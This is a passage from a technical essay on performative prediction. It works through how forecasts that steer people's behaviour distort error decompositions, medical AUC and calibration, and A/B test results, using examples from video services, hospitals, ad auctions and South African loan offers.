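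change in irreducible loss = Δ(1 − 2q) − Δ².

These add up to Δ(1 − 2p), the total change in loss derived earlier. A push can change the average of a numerical outcome without changing the noise, but it generally can't do this for a yes-or-no outcome, because the noise q(1 − q) depends on the average.

### The missing covariance

The derivation of the three-part formula treats the average pushed outcome as fixed while the prediction varies between training samples. But the platform pushes toward the prediction, and Shmueli and Tafti themselves write the personalized push as a function of it. If a different training sample had given a higher prediction, the platform would have pushed the user higher. The modified outcome ỹ and the prediction therefore vary together, and the full expression is

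expected error = Var(ỹ) + (mean of ỹ − mean of f̂)² + Var(f̂) − 2Cov(ỹ, f̂).

The final covariance term measures how closely outcomes follow predictions across training samples. Shmueli and Tafti's derivation sets this term to zero and also omits the part of Var(ỹ) that arises because the push varies with the prediction.

Omitting the covariance does no harm for a single model that is already trained. Its prediction for people with the same features is constant, so the variance and covariance are both zero, and the bias is just that model's error. The covariance does matter to whether pushing people toward their predicted outcomes can make up for the errors of a model trained on too little data. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that the benefit may be negligible compared with such a model's variance. But if people follow the predictions closely, they also follow the erratic ones, so the push removes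 part of the variance too.

### Pushing outcomes part of the way

Suppose a service predicts how many hours each viewer will watch in a month, and each viewer's total moves a fraction k of the way from what it would have been toward the prediction. If y is the original total, then

ỹ = y + k(f̂ − y), so ỹ − f̂ = (1 − k)(y − f̂).

Steering multiplies every error by 1 − k, so it multiplies the squared error by (1 − k)². With k = 0.3, that factor is 0.49. A model whose squared error would have been 100 scores 49 and beats a rival that steers no one and scores 60. If k is −0.3, so that viewers move away from the predictions, the factor is 1.69 and the squared error rises to 169.

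If the original 100 consisted of 60 noise, 15 squared bias and 25 variance, the two formulas give different answers at k = 0.3:

| | Before the push | After the push | After the push, by Shmueli and Tafti's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 29.40 | 29.40 |
| Squared bias | 15 | 7.35 | 7.35 |
| Variance | 25 | 12.25 | 25.00 |
| Total | 100 | 49.00 | 61.75 |

An analyst who ignored the covariance would conclude that the service still loses to the rival, when it actually wins easily.

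This calculation assumes that the service can respond to individuals as the month goes on. If it predicts 10 hours and a viewer is heading for 20, it has to notice and hold that viewer back to 17. A service that knows only the viewer's features can shift the average for similar viewers but not the differences between them. The noise then stays at 60 and the other 40 shrinks to 19.6, for a total of 79.6, which is worse than the rival's. How much a push helps therefore depends on whether it reduces the noise.

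The (1 − k)² rule also fails for the Brier score, because the outcome is either "yes" or "no" and steering can only move its probability. Group A had a 60% chance of watching and a forecast of 80%. Moving the chance 30% of the way to the forecast, to 66%, multiplies the squared distance between chance and forecast by 0.49, from 0.04 to 0.0196. But the irreducible loss only falls from 0.24 to 0.2244, so the Brier score goes from 0.28 to 0.244. Multiplying the whole score by 0.49 would give 0.137, which is far too low.

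### What a buyer of the predictions gets

Shmueli and Tafti are particularly concerned with platforms that sell predictions to advertisers, insurers and other businesses. Such a platform might demonstrate its accuracy on a sample of its own users while pushing them, then stop pushing after the sale. Suppose an insurer chooses this platform because its error is 49 and a rival's is 60. When the insurer scores people whom nobody is pushing, the error returns to 100. To keep the advertised accuracy, the insurer would have to buy the pushing as well as the predictions.

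The insurer's error might even exceed 100. An insurer wants risky drivers to become safer, and if it uses the scores to achieve that, outcomes could move away from the predictions. At k = −0.3, its error would be 169. The platform's measured accuracy improves when drivers with high scores have accidents, so pushing for accuracy would work against what the insurer wants.

If the buyer knew k, it could recover the original error by dividing 49 by 0.49. But it can't learn k without data on people the platform left alone, and Shmueli and Tafti think a buyer is unlikely to be able to work out the unsteered error from the steered one. They also argue that a buyer's routine A/B tests, which compare two randomly chosen groups of users, wouldn't reveal the scheme. Pushed users would be spread evenly over both groups, so the effect would cancel out.

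The cancellation is not exact if the platform pushes toward fixed predictions, because the push also reduces the effect of whatever the buyer is testing. With k = 0.3, an advertising campaign that would have raised spending by $10 per person appears to raise it by $7. But the buyer has nothing to compare the $7 with, so Shmueli and Tafti's conclusion still holds.

Scoring both models on the same users is a better test. Suppose the rival is the best possible predictor, so its error of 60 is all noise, and the average squared gap between the two models' predictions is 40. On users the platform has pushed toward its predictions, the rival's error is (1 − k)² × 60 + k² × 40. At k = 0.3 this is 33, against 49 for the platform's model, so the better model still has the lower error. The ranking reverses only when k exceeds 0.5, which means users end up closer to the platform's predictions than to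 what they would otherwise have done.

A company can mislead itself in the same way when it tests a model on selected users before releasing it to everyone. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider, the test users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. They prove upper bounds on the error in this case. The bounds loosen as more of the users respond to the predictions. In one of their examples, a company tests a routing app in San Francisco before offering it to the whole Bay Area.

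### When accuracy rises because patients do worse

In medicine, pushing outcomes toward predictions can lead to deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

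To see what happens to the model's scores, suppose the two groups are equally large. In the slow-growing tumor group, 70% of patients survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The model forecasts 70% survival for the first group and 40% for the second, which was correct when everyone received treatment. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half.

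| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.225 | 0.185 |
| Distance from best predictor | 0 | 0.020 |

Both the AUC and the Brier score improve, while an additional 10% of all patients die within six months. The forecasts become less accurate for patients with fast-growing tumors, but the loss still falls because those patients' deaths become more certain.

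Such a case doesn't require extreme assumptions. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment, even when they considered only treatments that help on average. They also proved that if a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients predicted to do well, the AUC can't fall after deployment, regardless of how well the model ranked patients beforehand.

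A rising AUC can equally be good news. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and the model led it to treat the patients with the best prospects, a higher AUC would mean that those patients were living longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
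| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only if there are two kinds of patients, in the same proportions before and after. One kind then gets the same treatment as before, so any change in the AUC must come from the other. Real hospitals have many kinds of patients, and earlier treatment varied among them, so we can't tell from the AUC alone where a change came from.

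A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy case, since 20% of patients survived where the model forecast 40%. But a model that saves lives can also lose its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their two-group setting, a model that stays calibrated after deployment has changed nobody's chance of the outcome, and they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The overall survival rate stays the same because it equals a calibrated model's average forecast, which doesn't change if the patients and their forecasts are the same before and after deployment.

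"Useless" is too strong, because their theorem allows the model to change who gets treated as long as the treatment had no effect on those patients' survival. If fast-growing tumors hadn't responded to radiotherapy, the hospital's model would have stayed calibrated while serving its purpose of sparing patients the side effects.

Retraining can bring a model closer to the best predictor without helping anyone. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that decides who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model rules out anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant gets a forecast of 9%, is refused ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model gives similar patients a forecast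 of 0%. Its distance from the best predictor shrinks with each round of retraining, but even if ECMO improves, the data will never show that these patients could now survive.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. These patients could help a lot, but doctors may have treated them because they looked stronger than the forecast implied.

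Some self-fulfilling predictions leave the outcome unchanged. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls them operative, as opposed to transformative. For example, a patient who is predicted to die may die because doctors withdrew treatment, but would have died anyway. Such a prediction has no steering gain. But the patient's record doesn't show which kind of prediction it was, and doctors lose the chance to find out whether treatment would have worked.

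### When accuracy falls because a warning works

Hospitals can make a good model look wrong by acting on its predictions, as schools can by helping at-risk students. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high predicted risk give fluids and hydrocortisone, and if these work, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop.

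Suppose a group of patients would have an 80% chance of low blood pressure without extra treatment, and the model correctly forecasts 80%. Its Brier score would be 0.16. If treatment cuts the chance to 5%, the score rises to 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% for everyone. The irreducible loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0475, because nearly all the patients now avoid low blood pressure. But the distance rises from 0 to 0.5625, because the forecast still describes what would have happened without the extra treatment.

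Retraining would bring the forecast down to 5%. If doctors then concluded from the new forecast that these patients needed no extra treatment, the danger would return. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) traces the problem to the training data, which were collected before anyone acted on the model's forecasts.

Public forecasts have the same difficulty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used models to estimate how many critical care beds they would need. *Performative paternalism* (2025) explains that people may respond to worsening conditions by distancing more than the modelers expected, which makes the forecasts less accurate. If a predicted bed shortage never came, the model may have been wrong or people may have heeded it, and the error alone doesn't show which.

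Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often doctors follow a model's advice. If doctors follow it closely and the model then seems to overestimate risk, the advice may be working, and withdrawing the model would be a mistake. But patients might have improved for some other reason, such as better nursing. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore favor trials that randomly assign the model to some hospitals, units or caregivers and compare how the patients fare, as do van Amsterdam and colleagues.

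## Running an experiment that measures both parts

A trial that gives a model to a random group of people and compares their outcomes with everyone else's measures the model's effect on outcomes. To measure learning and steering as well, a firm only has to score both models on both groups.

### Scoring both models in both arms

For the video service, the procedure is as follows.

1. Freeze both models. Fix in advance the loss function, the clips to score and how long to wait for outcomes.
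2. Assign each viewer at random to one of two groups, called arms. One arm gets the old deployment and the other gets the new one, including whatever the service does with the forecasts, such as promoting clips.
3. Run both models on every viewer in both arms. Only the assigned model's forecasts affect what a viewer sees. The other model's forecasts are shadow scores.
4. Store every forecast before the outcome happens.
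5. Once the waiting period is over, average each model's loss in each arm. This gives the four risks.
6. Subtract to get the learning gain and the steering gain, and report both with intervals, next to the four risks.

Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, apart from chance differences, and both arms run over the same weeks. If the new model's loss then differs between the arms by more than chance would produce, the deployment caused the difference.

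Step 4 guards against the common mistake of computing a forecast after the fact, when the viewing history can already include the clip and make the forecast look far more accurate than it was. If storing every forecast is too expensive, the firm can store the features as they stood at the time and rerun a frozen model later. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) does this with advertising auctions, replaying each logged request through a second model to find out which ad that model would have chosen and what it would have bid.

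An ordinary A/B test scores each model only in its own arm, so it measures the total gain but can't separate learning from steering. In the two-group example, the old model's loss would be 0.25 and the new model's 0.16, a total gain of 0.09. The actual learning gain of −0.03 and steering gain of 0.12 produce these losses, but a learning gain of 0.09 with no steering would produce them too. Shadow scores for the new model in the old arm distinguish these cases by providing Risk(θ, D(φ)), the only extra risk needed for the split.

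### How precise the estimates are

Suppose each arm has 10,000 viewers, each shown one clip. In the old arm, the old model's loss is always 0.25 because it forecasts 50% for everyone. The new model's loss is 0.04 for the 60% of viewers who do what it forecast as more likely and 0.64 for the other 40%. These two losses differ by 0.6, so the variance of the new model's loss is 0.6² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0864. The standard error of the learning gain, meaning the typical size of its random error, is the square root of 0.0864/10,000, or about 0.003.

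In the new arm, 80% of viewers do what the forecast favored, so the variance is 0.6² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0576. The steering gain compares different people, so the two variances add up. Its standard error is the square root of (0.0864 + 0.0576)/10,000, or about 0.004. If the averages came out exactly as expected, the service would report:

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
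| Learning gain | −0.030 | 0.0029 | −0.036 to −0.024 |
| Steering gain | 0.120 | 0.0038 | 0.113 to 0.127 |
| Total gain | 0.090 | 0.0024 | 0.085 to 0.095 |

The total is more precise than either part because the errors in the parts partly cancel. The new model's loss in the old arm is subtracted in the learning gain and added in the steering gain. If the old arm happens to contain unusually many viewers whom the new model predicts badly, the learning gain comes out too low and the steering gain too high by the same amount. In this example the correlation between the two estimates is −0.77. Treating them as independent would give the total a standard error of 0.0048, twice the correct figure. A simple way to get correct intervals for both gains and the total is to resample viewers within each arm many times and recompute both gains each time. If viewers have several clips each, the analyst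 should keep each viewer's clips together when resampling, since one person's outcomes tend to be related.

The learning gain also benefits from pairing, because both models face the same people. For one person with outcome y and forecasts p₁ and p₂, the difference in squared loss is

(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2y),

so the luck in y matters only as much as the forecasts differ. The steering gain has no such protection, and it gets hard to detect when updates are small. In the earlier case where the service moved its forecasts only to 53% and 47%, the steering gain was 0.0012. Its standard error with 10,000 viewers per arm would be 0.0004. The gain has shrunk to a hundredth of its former size and the standard error only to about a ninth, so the estimate is now 3 standard errors from zero instead of 32.

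All these intervals describe two frozen models. A firm that retrains between rounds and wants to draw conclusions about the whole process has an additional source of error, because a chance error in one round's model changes the data from which the next round's model learns. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how such errors accumulate, and Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, extended the theory and tested it. For a model with a single parameter, suppose an error of 1 in one round shifts the next round's model by b. If S is the variance from fresh sampling, then

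new variance = b² × old variance + S,

which settles at S/(1 − b²). In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, a lender's interest rates strongly affect who borrows, and b is about 0.57. The formula then gives a variance 1.49 times S, and an interval based on S alone should contain the true value about 89% of the time instead of 95%. In 10,000 simulated runs, such intervals contained it 88.8% of the time, against 94.7% for intervals with the correction. When b was 0.13, in a simulation based on a school program, the correction made almost no difference. These intervals are for model parameters, so applying them to the two gains would take a further step.

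### Adding an arm without predictions

The firm can measure each model's total steering by adding a third arm in which people get no predictions. This arm supplies the fixed baseline described earlier, and the firm shadow-scores both models there too. The arm can be fairly small. In the earlier case where half of each group watched on the baseline, the new model's steering gain was 0.18. With only 1,000 viewers in the third arm, the standard error of that gain would be about 0.01.

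In medicine such a group is called a holdout set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors would see the score for most patients but treat the holdout patients without it, following usual practice. The hospital has to choose the holdout patients at random. It can't use patients who received a score and then went untreated, because the score may be why doctors didn't treat them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that random selection makes the use of the score the only difference between the groups, as with a treatment in a clinical trial.

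The holdout patients are worse off, because their doctors will direct aspirin less accurately. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that omitting a holdout can be less ethical, because a score retrained on patients it has already influenced becomes inaccurate for everyone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout grows only with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm. They chose the holdout size to suit retraining, but someone who only wants to measure steering can calculate the size from the standard error, as above.

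### Randomizing individual predictions

Comparing the arms measures the combined effect of everything that changes with a deployment. To isolate the effect of a person's own forecast, the service can add a little random noise to each forecast before using it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) developed this method for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. They wanted to detect feedback loops. For example, a classifier marks a result as news, the search engine features it, people click on it more, and the extra clicks make it look even more like news. In a large system, people may not know every way a prediction can affect later data. But the noise is random, so if it correlates with later data beyond what chance would produce, the predictions must have affected that data.

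Wager and colleagues regress the next day's predictions on the noise, and the same regression works for outcomes. Its standard error is roughly

√(variance of the outcome ÷ (number of people × variance of the noise)),

where the variance of the outcome is what remains among people with the same original forecast. In the new arm of the example that variance is 0.16. With 10,000 viewers and noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.08. That is precise enough if the chance of watching rises by two thirds of a point for every point on the forecast, which is the average response between the old deployment and the new one. With noise of 0.01 the standard error would be 0.4, which is useless. More noise gives a better measurement and worse predictions, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes. Noise of 0.05 would raise the Brier score by 0.0025 if viewers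 didn't respond to it.

The service never has to switch the model off, which Wager and colleagues consider a major advantage because other software may depend on the model. Researchers outside a firm can sometimes randomize too, for example with a browser extension that rearranges search results. Because the noise averages out over the population, however, the method can't detect responses to the deployment as a whole, such as video makers changing their videos. Small amounts of noise also measure only the response to small changes in the prediction. Building a full response curve from them requires assuming, as Wager and colleagues do, that the effect of the published prediction adds to whatever would have happened without it.

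### When the arms affect each other

Interference means that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. For example, viewers in the new arm may tell friends in the old arm about a clip. Suppose this moves viewing in the old arm a tenth of the way toward viewing in the new arm, to 62% and 38%. The new model's loss in the old arm falls from 0.28 to 0.268. The learning gain appears to be −0.018 instead of −0.03, and the steering gain 0.108 instead of 0.12, so part of the steering gain is wrongly counted as learning. The total is still 0.09, because the old model's loss stays at 0.25 however people behave, so an ordinary A/B test would not reveal the interference.

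An analyst can look for interference by varying the share of viewers in the new arm. If behavior in the old arm changes with that share, people are affecting one another across the arms. The analyst can also check whether old-arm viewers who have many friends in the new arm behave differently from similar viewers who have few.

The usual remedy is to randomize whole clusters of people who influence mostly one another, such as towns or schools. This reduces precision, because people in a cluster tend to resemble each other. The standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between the losses of two people in the same cluster. With 100 clusters of 100 viewers in each arm and a ρ of only 0.05, the standard error of the steering gain rises from 0.004 to 0.009.

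If the service can't find good clusters, it can switch everyone between the two models in alternating periods, a design called a switchback. The two arms then never run at the same time, but people carry their habits from one period to the next. In the earlier case, where a population moves 30% of the remaining way toward its new behavior in each round, switching models every round shrinks the difference in viewing between the two models to 18% of its full size. The service then measures a steering gain of 0.021 instead of 0.12. If it switches every three rounds and measures in the last round of each period, it measures 0.059. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer periods to compare. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, add that switchbacks need a lot of traffic for short stretches, which makes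 them hard to use on a large platform.

### Arms that share training data

During a test, many services keep retraining their models on data pooled from both arms. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In the two-group example, the pooled data would show 70% of group A and 30% of group B watching. The old arm's model would learn those figures instead of the 60% and 40% it would have learned running alone. If the service promotes clips based on those figures, viewing in the old arm will change too. The experiment would then measure the four risks for a pair of models that would not exist without it.

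Brennan and colleagues found signs of this on a large recommender system. In a quarter of the test, split by country, the new algorithm promoted recently published content. People in countries that kept the old algorithm also watched more recent content, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of the countries that had switched. Countries that had switched showed almost no such pattern, so the influence ran mainly in one direction. Brennan and colleagues concede that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof, but it suggests that effects can spread even between clusters as large as countries.

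The bias can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. A greedy algorithm always picks the option that has done best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its shortfall relative to the best option then grows in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, it learns from those experiments without running them itself, and its shortfall stops growing. The A/B test then favors the greedy algorithm, even though it would do much worse if the company used it for everyone. The paper also proves that sharing data preserves the ranking when the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much.

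Li and colleagues propose testing for the reversal by giving the A/B test's apparent winner more traffic and seeing whether overall performance falls. If it does, that algorithm is probably the wrong choice.

The simplest remedy is to freeze both models, but then the experiment can't show how they would develop with retraining. Another is to train each model only on data from its own arm. This leaves each model with less training data, and if the arms are unequal, the model in the smaller arm is affected more. A firm that wants a small test can avoid this imbalance by choosing two small arms of equal size and leaving everyone else on the old model, outside the comparison. Brennan and colleagues also consider splitting the catalog, so that each arm has its own users and its own items. In their simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, all three of their designs reduced the bias. At the settings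 they report in most detail, splitting the catalog worked best and clustering worst, though clustering was the only design that didn't create a new bias from having less data or fewer items. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the pooled data and weights each record by how likely it was to come from each arm, though those probabilities can be hard to estimate.

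Oh and colleagues compared several of these remedies at Dable, an advertising company in Seoul that bids for ad space in automated auctions. A reference model served all the traffic from one advertiser on one exchange for two days and trained only on its own data. For the next two days, it shared the traffic equally with an older model. The company used the mixed log to train four versions of the new model, then ran them alongside the reference model for three days, giving each of the five models a fifth of the traffic. A good remedy should bring a version's cost per click close to the reference model's, whether that raises or lowers it.

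| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: own log, all traffic | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| Both models' logs | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Own log, half the traffic | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Both logs, except where the older model bid higher | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Both logs, except where the models disagreed strongly | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

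The two filtered versions came closest to the reference, but every version's interval overlaps the reference's, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The reference had also learned from earlier days than the others, and the market may have changed in between. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, where they knew the true answer, separate training removed 88% of the distortion in the model's ad choices and the best filter removed 92%. Where separate training is feasible, it seems to provide most of the benefit.

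### Effects that build or fade

People may take weeks to respond to a new model, or may respond strongly while it is new and then lose interest. With the population that moves 30% of the way each round, the steering gain would be only 0.036 after one round, before eventually reaching 0.12. The analyst should therefore plot the steering gain against the time since each person first got the new model. If the curve is still rising or falling when the test ends, the test was too short.

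A longer run delays the results and gives interference more time to build up. Starting new groups of viewers on different dates helps separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the calendar, because the analyst can compare people in the same week who have had the model for different lengths of time.

Some effects never appear in a small test, however long it runs. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a thumbnail redesign at the games platform Roblox. Tests before each of its two launches found no significant effect, but analyses after the launches found an improvement. One possible reason is that creators redesigned their thumbnails once enough people were seeing the new format. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for the improvement and don't explain how they ruled out other changes after launch, so the case is suggestive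 at best. Their argument is still sound, because when 5% of users get a new model, creators still work for the other 95%, and the test can't measure how creators would respond to a full launch.

Zheng and Zhao recommend increasing the new model's share in stages, including one with an equal split, and checking whether its effect grows. A growing effect is a warning that the full launch will differ from the test. Increasing the share exposes more people to a model that may be worse, and the effect measured at an equal split can still be much smaller than the effect of a full launch.

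### Drift from other causes

Running both arms at once is most useful when something else also changes viewing, as in the earlier example of a model launched just before the holidays. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B watched in November, and 80% and 20% watched in December, after the new model had replaced the old one for everyone. A before-and-after comparison gives a steering gain of 0.12. But suppose the holidays alone would have moved viewing to 65% and 35%. If the service had kept a random half of its viewers on the old model, the new model's loss on their December data would have been 0.25. Subtracting its loss of 0.16 on the other half's data gives a steering gain of 0.09. The remaining 0.03 came from the holidays.

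The old arm measures the drift directly, since its model stays the same while its data change. A no-prediction arm can do this too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want hospitals to have one partly because a hospital needs to know how the risk without the score changes as patients and treatments change.

Even with randomization, the result depends on the season. The 0.09 is correct for December, but in June the same model might steer people more or less. A firm that needs a figure for the whole year has to repeat the test or keep it running, which means leaving some people on a model it may already know is worse. Switchbacks are more exposed to drift because the two models run at different times. Li and colleagues point out that if one model runs during a rainy week, umbrella sales caused by the rain may be attributed to it. Randomizing the order of many short periods evens this out, but short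 periods make the carryover worse.

### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Banks see repayments only from people they lend to. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a 5% chance of defaulting and the other half have a 20% chance, and the new model forecasts both correctly. The old deployment lends to everyone, and the new one lends only to the safer half. The new model's loss is 0.104 in the old arm and 0.048 in the new arm. The loss is lower in the new arm only because its records leave out the riskier half, but the difference of 0.056 looks like a steering gain even though nobody's chance of default has changed.

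This failure is easy to spot if the bank logs forecasts for every applicant. The analyst can then compare how many people in each arm have a recorded outcome and what the models forecast for them. Here the new arm would have outcomes for half as many people, all with forecasts of 5%. Restricting the comparison to applicants who would get a loan under both deployments returns the apparent steering gain to zero, but leaves out everyone else. To include the others, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally reject, and accept the losses.

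Replaying the models is not enough when selection depends partly on other people's choices. In Oh and colleagues' auctions, the company gets a record only if its bid wins, which depends on rivals' bids. A bank likewise can't always work out who would have accepted a loan on different terms. In that case, randomizing again after people have chosen can separate selection from the effect on behavior.

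### Randomized loan offers in South Africa

Lenders often charge more to people they expect to default. If those people then default more often, the forecast may have been right, or the high rate may have helped cause the defaults. Randomizing the rate doesn't fully separate these explanations, because a high rate may put off careful borrowers and attract people in financial trouble. Defaults could then rise with the rate even if the rate itself made nobody less likely to repay.

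Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, avoided the problem by randomizing at two points. They worked with a South African lender that made small loans to poor working people, typically for four months and at about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records. Each letter offered an interest rate drawn at random, between 3.25% a month and the customer's previous rate. After customers applied and a loan officer approved them, a computer displayed the actual contract rate, which for 41% of them was lower than the rate in the letter. Once the paperwork was complete, 47% learned that they could have the same rate on further loans for a year if they kept up their repayments.

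This design lets researchers compare borrowers who accepted different offers but ended up with the same contract. Any difference in default between them must come from who chose to borrow. Researchers can also compare borrowers who accepted the same offer but received different contracts, in which case any difference in default must come from the contract. Both comparisons depend on the later rates being a surprise. Karlan and Zinman found that the hidden rates were unrelated to who applied and whom the loan officers approved, and no approved applicant turned down the loan.

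Of the customers who got a letter, 5,028 (8.7%) applied, and 4,348 of those received a loan. Only for these 4,348 could Karlan and Zinman observe repayment. They measured default in three ways, with the following results in percentage points and standard errors in parentheses:

| | Share of debt past due | Share of months in arrears | Loans in collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 | 22 | 12 |
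| Offered rate, per extra point a month | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.7 (0.5) |
| Contract rate, per extra point a month | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.3) | +0.1 (0.5) |
| Promise of the same rate on later loans | −1.9 (1.0) | −2.8 (1.1) | −2.5 (1.2) |

The promise had the clearest effect, reducing default by 13% to 21% of the average, depending on the measure. Karlan and Zinman take this as a rough estimate of how much default results from borrowers' incentives. The evidence that a high rate on the current loan causes default is much weaker. Only the effect on months in arrears is even marginally significant. For loans in collection, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.1 points for each extra point of interest. The average discount was 3.5 points a month, so the results are consistent with the discount preventing almost 4 loans in 100 from going to collection, or with it having no effect.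 The offered rate had no significant effect either, so there is little sign that high rates attracted worse borrowers. However, these borrowers had already repaid this lender. Selection could matter more among first-time borrowers, who defaulted twice as often as repeat borrowers and about whom the lender knew less.

The experiment measured default, not prediction error, but the conversion rule connects the two. If a model had forecast a 12% chance of collection for every borrower, any change in the actual share of borrowers sent to collection would change the Brier score by 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76 times as much. The promise would have lowered the score by 0.025 × 0.76 = 0.019, from about 0.106. Higher interest rates that caused more defaults would have raised it, because the forecasts are below 50%.

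## When logged predictions and outcomes are enough

Many firms can't run experiments like these, but they have logs of what a model predicted and what happened afterwards. Logs from one deployment are enough to measure the learning gain, because an analyst can run the new model on them. The steering gain is harder to measure because it depends on how people would behave under a model that nobody has deployed, and the logs determine that only under special conditions.

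### Why a deterministic model hides its own effect

Suppose a video service predicts how far each viewer's watching this month will be above or below average. It uses one feature, X, which is the same figure for last month. The outcome Y depends on both the feature and the prediction:

Y = bX + a × prediction + noise.

Here b is the carry-over from last month and a is the effect of the prediction. The old model predicts 0.8X for everyone, so the formula becomes Y = (b + 0.8a)X + noise. The logs show a slope of 1.0, which means that b + 0.8a = 1.0. Many pairs of b and a satisfy this equation, and they imply different results for a new model that predicts 1.2X:

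| b | a | Slope in the logs | Slope under the new model | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.05 |

The steering gains are in units where the average of X² is 1. On the logged data, the new model predicts 1.2X where the average outcome is 1.0X, which adds (1.2 − 1.0)² = 0.04 to its squared error. If predictions have no effect, this added error remains after launch. If a is 0.5, the average outcome rises to match the prediction and the added error disappears. If a is 1.25, the average outcome rises past the prediction and the added error grows to 0.09.

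Collecting more logs would not help, because every viewer's data yields the same equation. The causal effect is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. To measure the effect of a prediction, the analyst needs to compare people who have the same features but received different predictions. A deterministic model always gives people with the same features the same prediction, so the logs contain no such comparisons. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

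An accurate model is no easier to analyze. If the old model had predicted exactly X and outcomes had averaged exactly X, both b = 1 with a = 0 and b = 0.5 with a = 0.5 would fit the logs. Comparing people who received high and low predictions doesn't help either. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences* that such a comparison may show only that the predictor can tell the two groups apart.

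A second deployment provides a second equation. If the service launches the new model and the slope rises to 1.2, b + 1.2a = 1.2, and the two equations together give a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. But this assumes that nothing else changed between the deployments, so that b stayed the same. If predictions have no effect and the holidays raised b from 1.0 to 1.2, the logs would be the same. If the holidays raised b by only 0.1, a would be 0.25.

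### Using the recorded prediction as an input

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when logs from a single deployment are enough. In their causal diagram, features affect both the prediction and the outcome, and the prediction also affects the outcome. The diagram has no arrow from the prediction back to the features, or from one person's prediction to another person's outcome.

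*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) named this setting outcome performativity. A graduation forecast fits the setting because it may affect whether a student graduates but can't change last year's test scores. Bank credit scoring doesn't fit if applicants change their card use to get a better score. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that car navigation doesn't straightforwardly fit either. A driver's journey time also depends on the information the service gives other drivers.

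The quantity to estimate is the response function,

M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(prediction = p)],

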